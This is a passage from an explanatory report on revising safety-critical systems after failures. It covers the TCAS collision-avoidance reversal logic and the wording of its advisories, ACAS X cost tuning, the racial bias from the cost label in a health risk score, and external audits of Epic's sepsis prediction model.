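*Final Report*, a University of Glasgow review of the BFU's findings, says that Swiss air traffic organisations missed chances to learn from two earlier near-misses that resembled the events before the collision. The organisations had sound written procedures for managing safety but lacked the staff and experience to carry them out.

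### The new procedure

In November 2003, ICAO amended its procedures to require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. Pilots must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. The main exception is when following the advisory would clearly endanger the aircraft.

A pilot who overrides the system by following the controller also makes the other crew's advisory unreliable, which doesn't happen when a caseworker overrides a risk score. The Boeing's advisory to descend was safe only if the Tupolev climbed. In one of the European cases, over Belgium in July 2001, Arino's simulation suggests that the aircraft would have passed more than 1,000 feet apart, with no need for a reversal, if both crews had obeyed their first advisories.

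### The new reversal logic

Chabert's team had an improved software fix ready by 2004. It monitors whether the aircraft is moving in the direction of its advisory and, if not, stops assuming the pilot will comply. It also allows a reversal when the two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude.

*Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, 2006) reports how several organisations tested the fix. Their main measure was the risk ratio, which is the number of near-collisions with TCAS divided by the number without it. They counted a near-collision when two aircraft passed within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

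| Simulated traffic | Who follows the advisory | Version 7.0 | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Both aircraft | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| US | One aircraft | 9.7% | 8.1% |
| European | Both aircraft | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| European | One aircraft | 23.1% | 20.2% |

The fix made little difference across all traffic because the fault was rare. In simulations that concentrated on the fault, the fix cut near-collisions by 46%. TCAS gave substantial protection even when one pilot ignored it, but whether both pilots obeyed it mattered far more than the new software.

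The value of the fix therefore depended on how often pilots followed advisories. If they followed more than about 99% of them, the new logic would cause slightly more near-collisions than it prevented. Zeitlin and colleagues judged that level of compliance unrealistic, based on monitoring. Arino had led the work on the original fix, but the FAA, MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory also tested the new version. A manual review found a few significant logical errors in the proposed code, so at least part of the delay made the revision safer.

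### The misread instruction

The other change in version 7.1 was to a common advisory for slowing a climb or descent. In version 6.04a the voice said "reduce climb, reduce climb", and some pilots heard "climb". Version 7.0 replaced this with "adjust vertical speed, adjust", which didn't specify the direction. The cockpit display could also be confusing. Several European airlines checked their flight data and found that, when this advisory was the first in an encounter, crews responded in the wrong direction nearly 5% of the time.

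Chabert and Drévillon describe a case over France in 2003. An Airbus was climbing at 3,300 feet a minute towards its assigned altitude when TCAS issued an advisory to reduce the climb rate to 1,000. The crew misread it and increased the rate to more than 6,000. The aircraft overshot its altitude by 1,200 feet and passed another Airbus with 300 feet of vertical and 0.8 nautical miles of horizontal separation. If the crew had responded correctly, the other aircraft would not have received an advisory.

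Training helped but did not eliminate the mistakes. Version 7.1 therefore uses the instruction "level off, level off", which calls for a manoeuvre that pilots already knew. MIT Lincoln Laboratory examined this change and the reversal logic in more than eight million simulated encounters. Simulation can show whether levelling off is safe, but trials and monitoring are needed to show whether pilots understand the words. The first rewording had been a reasonable response to a real error, and only flight data revealed that it had introduced another.

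### How much risk the changes removed

Zeitlin and colleagues estimated the risk from the reversal fault in two steps. One airline had experienced the fault twice in about 423,000 flight hours, or 4.7 times per million hours. From the distances between aircraft in known cases, they put the chance that such an event ends in a collision at 0.46%. This gives

4.7 × 10⁻⁶ × 4.6 × 10⁻³ ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ collisions per flight hour.

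Europe had about 12.5 million flight hours a year, so it could expect roughly one collision every four years. Chabert and Drévillon added the risk from the misread instruction and estimated one collision every three years, falling to one every twelve years once the whole fleet had version 7.1. On these figures, the upgrade would prevent about one collision every four years.

These estimates are very uncertain because the frequency of the reversal fault was estimated from two events. Zeitlin and colleagues' 95% interval for that frequency runs from 0.57 to 17 per million hours. With everything else unchanged, that range corresponds to between one collision every 30 years and one every year.

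Later accident records provide a rough outcome audit of the prediction. At one collision every three years, there should have been about three over Europe between July 2002 and the end of 2011, before version 7.1 became compulsory on any aircraft there. No two airliners collided over Europe in that period. If the predicted rate had been correct, the chance of that was only about 1 in 25. The estimate was probably too high for those years, perhaps because more pilots obeyed TCAS after the 2003 rule. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS Safety Study* (2010) noted that the estimate still used rates from 2002 and 2005 and needed an update.

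Standards bodies published version 7.1 in 2008. Europe required it on new aircraft from March 2012 and on older ones before 1 December 2015, according to *TCAS version 7.1* (2012), a briefing from the international pilots' federation, IFALPA. The 2015 deadline was later than every retrofit deadline Chabert and Drévillon had modelled. The FAA, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, expected older versions to stay in use where authorised.

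### ACAS X: changing the costs

Engineers wrote and patched the rules of TCAS II by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, they specify what to avoid, and a computer derives the rules. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos explain the method in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012). Designers assign a large penalty to a near-collision and smaller ones to alerts, reversals and other disruptions. They also supply a model of how aircraft are likely to move and how pilots may respond.

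The computer works backwards from the moment of closest approach. For every situation *s* and possible advisory *a*, including no advisory, it calculates the expected cost:

Q(*s*, *a*) = C(*s*, *a*) + Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × min Q(*s′*, *a′*).

C is the immediate cost, and P is the probability that situation *s′* comes next. The last term is the expected cost of the best choice from there, and the sum covers all possible next situations. The computer stores the results in a table, and in flight the system looks up the advisory with the lowest expected cost.

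Suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an alert carries a penalty of 20 (the numbers here are invented). If the chance of a near-collision is 0.1% without an alert and 0.02% with one, the average penalty is 10 points for staying silent and 22 for alerting, so the system stays silent. A few seconds later, the chances are 0.5% and 0.05%. The average penalty is now 50 points for staying silent and 25 for alerting, so the system alerts. If designers raised the penalty for an alert to 50, the average penalty for alerting would be 55 and the system would wait a little longer.

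*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable Operational Performance* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how designers tune these costs. They run a version of the logic through large sets of simulated encounters, then review its near-collisions, unnecessary alerts and instructions that pilots might find hard to accept. They adjust the costs or the model, recompute the table and test again.

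This makes the objective explicit and easy to revise, but the penalties do not directly measure harm. A designer may raise the penalty for an alert simply because the last version produced too many. The result also depends on the model of pilots and aircraft. ACAS X treats the pilot's response as uncertain, which is better than assuming the pilot will obey. Jeannin and colleagues used mathematical proof to check an early version in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), and found situations where its advice conflicted with their safety conditions. US and European standards bodies published the first ACAS X standard in 2018.

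### Whether pilots comply

Whether pilots comply with advisories affects the risk of collision more than any of the software changes did, but the published compliance figures depend on how compliance is defined. Chabert and Drévillon's 2008 model used an 80% response rate, consistent with monitoring in European airspace. Around Boston, where a radar had recorded advisories since 1994, Zeitlin and colleagues reported that most pilots failed to respond promptly and correctly. The two findings are compatible because a pilot can respond to an advisory but climb more slowly than TCAS required.

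Both figures are far too old to serve as current rates, and they mostly predate the "level off" instruction, which should have removed one source of error. Airlines can measure their own compliance from flight recorders, and EUROCONTROL and the airline association IATA have published guidance on doing so. In its 2022 bulletin, EUROCONTROL still called "follow the RA" the most important lesson of the near-collision over Japan.

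### Near-miss reports

Flight recorders and radar show what an aircraft did but rarely why, so aviation relies partly on confidential reports to learn the reasons. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The US set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to spread such warnings. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days.

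This protection addresses the problem Argyris described, that people who expect blame may withhold information. Japanese courts convicted two controllers of professional negligence over the 2001 near-collision, and SKYbrary's *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001* classifies the event under legal process.

Even protected reports are a biased sample, because people choose whether to report and those who fear a penalty have an extra incentive to do so. NASA warns that its database cannot show how common a problem is. The number of reports is only a minimum count of incidents, and it may rise because there are more incidents or because people are more willing to report them. A crew that misread "adjust vertical speed" may not have known there was anything to report.

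The reversal fault shows how much voluntary reports can miss. Monitoring programmes found most of the 12 cases known by 2006, and Zeitlin and colleagues observed that cases turned up wherever someone ran a programme to look for them. EUROCONTROL's *EVAIR Safety Bulletin No 9*, which covers 2008 to 2011, separately lists manual reports and advisories collected automatically by radar. An analyst can use the radar data to estimate how often crews disobey TCAS and the manual reports to learn the crews' reasons.

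## A health risk score: changing what the model predicts

Many US health systems use a risk score to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra help. In 2019 researchers showed that one widely used score ranked Black patients below White patients who were equally sick. Its developer had trained it to predict medical spending, which it did accurately, so checking its predictions against spending would have revealed little wrong. The researchers also compared the scores with patients' health, and then worked with the developer on a new outcome for the score to predict.

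### The programme and the score

High-risk care management programmes provide dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments to people with conditions such as diabetes and heart failure. These programmes are expensive, so places are scarce. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied how the score worked at one large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent their doctor information from medical and insurance records and asked the doctor to consider enrolling them.

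The study did not name the developer. US Senator Wyden (2024) later identified it as Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group.

The model used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. Its label was total medical spending in the following year. Outside researchers rarely see a commercial model's inputs, label and scores, but here they saw all three and could link the scores to medical records. The sample, from 2013 to 2015, contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all of them insured.

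### Equal scores, unequal illness

If a score measures how much care people need, Black and White patients with the same score should be equally sick on average. For a score *R* and a measure of health *H*, this means

E[*H* | *R*, Black] = E[*H* | *R*, White],

where E is the average among patients of that race with that score. This is a calibration check across groups, but against an outcome that the developer had not trained the model to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues ran the same test with costs in place of health.

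The score passed as a predictor of costs because Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

The score understated how sick Black patients were relative to White patients. At the 97th percentile, where automatic referral began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. A count of conditions is an imperfect measure, because people who see doctors less often may have undiagnosed illnesses. The researchers therefore also looked at measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar, and found that Black patients were less healthy by these measures too than White patients with the same score.

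The score's bias against Black patients appears only when an auditor accounts for how sick patients were. On average, Black patients had 58% more active conditions than White patients but cost only 12% more. An auditor who looked only at scores could have concluded that the score favoured Black patients, because they made up 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, and their average score was slightly higher.

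The study's best-known estimate is that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatic referrals from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two patients at the margin were equally sick. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which are not known when a model makes its prediction, and it did not bring in sicker White patients from below the threshold. The 46.5% therefore measures the disparity under this definition, but a hospital should not expect a new label to produce that share.

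### Why spending was a poor proxy

Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The difference was still $1,144 among patients with the same specific illnesses.

Suppose two patients are equally sick, but one will cost $10,000 next year and the other $8,200. A model that predicts costs perfectly will give the second patient a lower score. The second patient would have to be sicker than the first to get the same score. Predicting spending more accurately can't remove this error, because the error comes from the gap between spending and need.

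Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending. Poorer patients may find it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work, even with insurance. Black patients may also trust the health system less or receive worse treatment from it. The researchers cite an experiment in which Black patients took up more preventive care when randomly assigned to a Black doctor. Their own data show the pattern of spending but not how much each cause contributed to it.

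Black patients also had lower costs from planned surgery in hospital and from specialists, and higher costs from emergency visits and dialysis. Some of their lower total spending may therefore reflect care that came too late.

Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, found the same bias beyond one hospital's records, in models trained to predict high spending in a nationally representative survey. Other convenient labels carry a similar risk, such as user ratings used to measure the quality of a chatbot's answers, or a sepsis label built from clinicians' actions.

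### Three labels compared

To isolate the effect of the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, again without race. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They trained the models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table shows what share of each outcome came from the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

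| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active conditions | Black share of top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Replacing the cost label with the illness label nearly doubles the share of Black patients in the top group. The group then accounts for more of the illness in the population (14.8%, up from 10.5%) but less of the spending (12.1%, down from 16.5%). A health system that wants to find its most expensive patients would therefore do better with the cost label.

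Whether this is a real loss depends on the programme's purpose. Predicting costs was defensible, since the programme was partly meant to save money. But Obermeyer and colleagues note that care management does not generally reduce total costs. It works mainly by preventing emergencies, and it can increase spending on primary care and help at home. Total spending also includes many bills that a nurse could not have prevented.

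Compared with the total-cost model, the avoidable-cost model found more of the avoidable spending, more of the illness and more Black patients. Even a health system that cared only about money might therefore prefer the avoidable-cost label. The illness model found almost as much avoidable spending as the total-cost model did.

In Argyris's terms, this goes beyond single-loop learning, because someone has to decide how the programme should balance saving money against treating illness. More data cannot settle that choice, but it can show how much of one aim the organisation gives up for the other, which is hard to see until someone has trained the alternative models.

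### What doctors did with the score

Doctors had the chance to correct the score, because they knew their patients and made many of the enrolment decisions. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who enrolled, 1.3% of the sample, with those selected by four simulated ways of filling the same number of places. In two simulations, the researchers kept the actual number of enrolments within each percentile of the score.

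| How the programme fills its places | Black share | Share of all active conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random within each percentile of the score | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Highest predicted illness within each percentile | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted costs overall | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Highest predicted illness overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Black patients made up 19.2% of the patients enrolled in the programme, compared with the 18.3% there would have been if the hospital had drawn names at random from patients with similar scores. The researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but they report a *P* value of 0.83 for the difference, which is compatible with no correction at all. The enrolled patients were also no sicker than those a random draw would have selected.

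This does not show that the doctors chose badly. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules and on which practice a patient attended. Doctors may have considered things the records didn't capture, such as whether a patient wanted the help. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a paper on proxy labels, uses the term "omitted payoffs bias" for cases where people care about things a model's label leaves out. If the hospital had recorded doctors' reasons for enrolling or passing over a patient, an auditor could tell good judgement from chance.

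The simulation that picked the sickest patients within each percentile suggests an easier revision, since it raised the Black share to 26.9% without replacing the original score. A hospital that couldn't replace its vendor's model might get part of this benefit by showing doctors a prediction of illness next to the score, though nobody tested whether doctors would use it.

### The developer's replication and the new label

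Obermeyer and colleagues sent their findings to the developer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. This confirmation was valuable because the original evidence came from one hospital and the company had no obvious interest in finding a problem.

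The researchers and the company then kept the inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

The 84% figure measures how much better the scores matched illness across the two groups. It does not mean that 84% of the patients who had missed out received care, or that anyone's health improved. The figure came from a test on existing records, and revalidation would need patients whom health systems had selected using the new label.

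Neither Optum nor its customers appear to have published such a revalidation or an account of a deployed fix. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that the researchers were still working with the developer when the study came out, and that they hoped to include the improvements in a later version. Optum thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading", according to a news report reposted by the AI Incident Database.

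On 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth about the product, Impact Pro. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it, as Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* reported. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker asked insurers what safeguards they had, according to the Office of Senator Wyden's *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*.

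More than four years later, Obermeyer told a Senate committee in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024) that "many of the biased algorithms we studied remain in use today". He was describing a family of algorithms from companies and public bodies, so his statement doesn't establish whether Optum changed this one. He proposed that public health programmes refuse to accept a cost prediction sold as a measure of "health needs". A buyer could enforce this by comparing the model's scores with outcomes in independent data, without seeing inside the model.

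At least one competitor, the risk-score vendor Milliman (2020), applied the study's definition to two of its own models for Medicare patients and reported no sign of racial bias. Those models relied on diagnoses, so the result may be right, but a vendor's test of its own product needs independent confirmation.

### What later re-analyses add

Obermeyer and colleagues could not release the medical records, so they published synthetic data that imitate them. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues used these data in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) to look for where the score went wrong. They converted each score into a predicted number of chronic conditions and grouped patients with similar medical histories.

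The overall averages matched almost exactly, with 1.35 conditions predicted and 1.36 observed. But the score was 0.78 conditions too low in a group of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, who made up a third of the data. It was too high in the four healthier groups, so the errors cancelled out in the overall average.

These results suggest that the racial gap had two parts. The score was too low for the sickest group overall, which included 49% of the Black patients' records and 33% of the White patients'. Within that group, the score also underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than White patients'. Recalibrating the score for the whole group would address only the first part.

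A model trained on health had no detectable racial gap within any group, though a small gap of 0.13 conditions remained overall. A comparison model trained on costs overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's. The original study had not looked for this error, and training on health removed it. Because the data are synthetic, these figures may not hold for the real patients.

An organisation may have no health data to train on. Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), a guide that grew out of this work, tells auditors to begin by asking what information an ideal algorithm would provide. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes the guide's warning that a model with a biased target will be biased whatever its inputs.

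The choice of inputs can still affect how large the bias is. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) used the released data to train simple and complex models on costs, and found that leaving out some predictors could make a model fairer and more accurate about medical need. Suppose one input records whether a patient lives near a specialist clinic. It may help predict spending even if it is only weakly related to illness, so including it would pull the scores further from need. A developer must still have some measure of medical need to know which inputs to drop.

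### Whether the sickest patients benefit most

Health systems want to enrol the patients whom the programme will help most, and they assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs. Obermeyer and colleagues state this assumption openly, but their audit does not test it, and even a perfect prediction of illness would leave it untested.

Suppose a programme has 100 places. Among the sickest patients, 60 in 100 would end up in hospital without the programme and 55 with it. Among moderately sick patients, the programme would cut the number from 30 to 18. A model trained to predict illness would select the sickest patients, which would keep 5 people out of hospital. Giving the places to moderately sick patients instead would keep 12 people out.

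These numbers are invented, but one randomised trial shows that very sick patients do not always benefit from extra help. *Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein and colleagues, 2020) evaluated a programme in Camden, New Jersey, that sent nurses and social workers to help people with repeated hospital stays and complex needs. The researchers randomly assigned 800 patients to the programme or to usual care. Within 180 days, 62.3% of the programme group had returned to hospital, compared with 61.7% of the usual-care group.

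Admissions fell sharply in the programme group, but they fell just as much in the usual-care group, probably because people enter such programmes when their health is unusually bad. The trial cannot show whether patients who were less sick would have gained more, and the Camden programme chose people by their hospital stays instead of a cost score. The result is still a good reason not to take the benefit for granted.

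The records in the Obermeyer study can't fill this gap. The researchers ran checks to rule out a large effect of the programme on patients' health in the same year, because that would have distorted their audit. Those checks support the audit, but they aren't evidence that the programme worked. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) found in the released data that using cost to measure illness misclassified patients at quite different rates among the enrolled and the unenrolled. The programme might have caused this by changing what patients spent, but the hospital did not enrol people at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

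A health system could test the assumption by allocating some places by lottery among patients at several levels of predicted illness, then comparing how many are later hospitalised. By the same standards as the lender's audit, detecting a fall in the share hospitalised from 30% to 18% would take about 195 patients in each arm, and a fall from 60% to 55% would take about 1,530. The hospital in the study had only about 1,300 enrolled patient-years in three years, so it would probably need partners to measure the smaller effect. Because places are already scarce, the lottery would change which patients go without the programme but not the number who do.

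## The Epic sepsis model: a new version after outside audits

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. Early antibiotics and fluids improve survival, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, have many other causes. In 2018 Epic Systems, a leading supplier of hospital record software in the US, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Outside audits found it much less accurate than Epic had reported, and in 2022 Epic released a second version. The new version ranks patients by risk more accurately, but there is still little evidence on whether either version saves lives.

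### What the first version predicted

Epic built version 1 from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. It is a logistic regression, like the one Dalal and colleagues fitted to the O-ring data, but with many more inputs. Every 20 minutes it calculates a score from 0 to 100 from the patient's record. Epic suggested that hospitals set the alert threshold between 5 and 8.

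Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan auditors, explained two weaknesses of the label in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, but hospitals bill for sepsis differently. Epic also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, although a warning would help most in cases they recognise late or miss.

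The inputs made this worse because they included antibiotic orders, from which a model can easily predict that a doctor suspects an infection.

### The Michigan audit

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores from 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. It replaced the billing label with a clinical definition close to those Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) use, and counted only scores from before a patient met that definition. The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

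At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model produced alerts for 18% of hospitalisations and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. A ward that admitted 1,000 such patients would see roughly this:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Staff would have to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The alerts did better than chance, since 22 of the 181 flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 12 expected in a random group of that size. But doctors were already treating most of the 22 promptly. Only about 5 did not receive timely antibiotics, so there were nearly 40 alerts for each patient whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

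Singh told the university that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it starts. He did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis. Epic's figure could be correct for its own label, just as the health risk score in the previous section predicted spending correctly.

### Scores given after treatment has begun

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2 pm and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. At 2.20 the model processes the orders, and the patient's score rises from 3 to 9. At 3 pm the patient's test results meet the formal definition of sepsis. An auditor who compares the score with the definition will record a correct warning 40 minutes early, even though the doctor learned nothing from it.

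Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They calculated version 1's accuracy three times on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. Each time, they counted only the scores from before a different cut-off. The strictest cut-off was the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, defined as an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors use to check for sepsis).

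| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases found | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is no better than chance. The last two rows differ widely because clinicians usually act before the formal definition applies. In 85% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, they had placed at least one of these orders by then.

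Leakage from doctors' orders doesn't explain the whole fall. The model also has less data early in a stay. The typical patient with sepsis had 22 orders on record at the first sign that clinicians suspected it, against 79 when they met the definition of sepsis. Kamran and colleagues therefore trained a simple comparison model on vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. On this comparison, more than half of Epic's fall could have happened without any leakage.

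How the researchers scored each stay may also have lowered the figures. They gave each hospitalisation its highest score, because a single high score is enough to set off an alert. Patients with sepsis typically met the definition within 5 hours, by which time they had about 15 scores, while patients without sepsis typically stayed for 86 hours and could have more than 250. The highest of 250 scores tends to exceed the highest of 15 even if both patients are equally ill, which may be why the AUC dropped slightly below 0.5. The test is still realistic, because a longer stay gives the model more chances to raise a false alarm.

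Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues (2023) compared the model with three older sepsis checklists at five hospitals. The model was more accurate at high thresholds, but TechTarget reported that its warnings came later and that it missed more cases. With thresholds of 8 to 10, it could have identified only 13% to 20% of patients before a clinician acted, according to EHRIntelligence.

Epic responded in *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) that most customers use lower thresholds, which produce earlier alerts. But lower thresholds also produce more false alarms, and Michigan's threshold of 6 already flagged nearly a fifth of patients.

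### Why accuracy differed between hospitals

Version 1 predicted sepsis much better at some hospitals than at others. Lyons and colleagues (2023) examined more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 and was lower in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. About 12% of stays involved sepsis at the hospitals with the two lowest AUCs, compared with 4% to 5% at those with the two highest.

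The lower AUC at hospitals with more sepsis is probably due to their sicker patients, who are harder to tell apart. A high rate of sepsis doesn't lower the AUC by itself. A racing heart and low blood pressure stand out in an emergency department where many people have minor injuries, but in intensive care half the patients may have both. Version 2 also had a lower AUC where patients were sicker. In tests at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts, its AUC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

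Local habits also matter. If doctors at the three original health systems ordered antibiotics at a different stage of illness than doctors at other hospitals, the model's weights would be wrong at those hospitals, even for similar patients.

### What version 2 changed

Epic told Becker's that it began work on version 2 in February 2021, four months before the Michigan audit appeared. The audit therefore can't have prompted the revision, though it may have influenced what Epic did next.

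The new label is Sepsis-3, an international definition from 2016. It requires a suspected infection, which researchers identify from records of a culture and antibiotics, and a marked decline in organ function. Epic said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that the definition did not exist when it developed the first model. The dates of the original data support this, although Sepsis-3 had been available for two years when Epic released version 1.

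Epic also replaced the single formula with many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the previous ones. Each health system can now train the model on its own records, and Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters. The inputs include vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and diagnoses. They still include procedures and medication, so they could reflect some of what doctors already suspect.

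Sepsis-3 solves the problem with billing codes but only part of the problem with clinicians' actions. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed, and who never received a culture or antibiotics, still counts as not having sepsis. A hospital could find some of these cases by asking doctors to review a sample of records, including those of patients who died without a sepsis diagnosis.

### Version 2 in four health systems

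The largest independent test of version 2 is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* by Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), which covers 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. All four had trained version 2 on their own patients and were already using it for alerts, while version 1 ran in the background for comparison.

Version 2 was better at every site. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 on the same patients. With both models set to find 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of version 2's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of version 1's.

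The improvement can't be measured by comparing 0.92 with the 0.63 from 2021, because the new study used a different definition of sepsis and included people who visited the emergency department and went home. Most of these people are easy to recognise as low-risk. Version 1 reached 0.84 at one site under these conditions.

The results again varied between sites. The table converts them to approximate numbers per 1,000 patients, with the threshold set so that the model finds 60% of sepsis cases.

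| Health system | AUC | Threshold | Patients with sepsis | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 41 | 25 | 165 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 64 | 38 | 110 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 60 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 18 | 11 | 40 |

A hospital needs its own validation because a threshold that works elsewhere may miss too many of its cases. Michigan had to set its alert threshold at 14 to find 60% of cases, and would have found fewer at Emory's threshold of 37.

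These figures also leave out some of the patients who became ill fastest. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if a patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis in that hour. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If we count them as missed, the model found about 42% of the hospital's cases instead of 60%.

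Version 2 did much better on the test that version 1 had failed in 2024. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. The median correct warning came 7.1 hours before that order at Michigan, but only 1.4 hours before it at Emory.

Because the alerts were live, they could have affected the outcomes. An alert might prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which would help the patient meet the Sepsis-3 definition and make the alert count as correct. A hospital that later retrains on these records would carry the error into the next model. The effect on outcomes was probably small, because the researchers found no significant change in the sepsis rate after the switch and all four sites had already used version 1 for alerts.

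### A silent test in Massachusetts

A hospital can avoid this problem by running the model without showing anyone the scores. Mass General Brigham did this in 2024, before deciding whether to use version 2. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Across 198,494 encounters, the AUC was 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition, 0.94 under one based on Medicare's quality measure and 0.85 under the CDC's.

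Two-thirds of those encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC for Sepsis-3 was only 0.75. This lower figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants alerts for its wards.

At a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model would flag 212 of every 1,000 patients. It would catch 24 of the 29 patients with sepsis and raise 188 false alarms. At every threshold, at least half the alerts were false.

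Dutta and colleagues also conclude that accuracy did not fall significantly when they counted only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis. But they dated the start of Sepsis-3 from the culture or the antibiotics, so removing scores from after those orders could hardly change the result. When they instead removed scores from after the first lactate test, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. In the four-system study, the drop for lactate was at most 0.02, so the two results conflict. The groups of patients compared may have differed, since another measure of accuracy improved in the Massachusetts analysis when the AUC fell.

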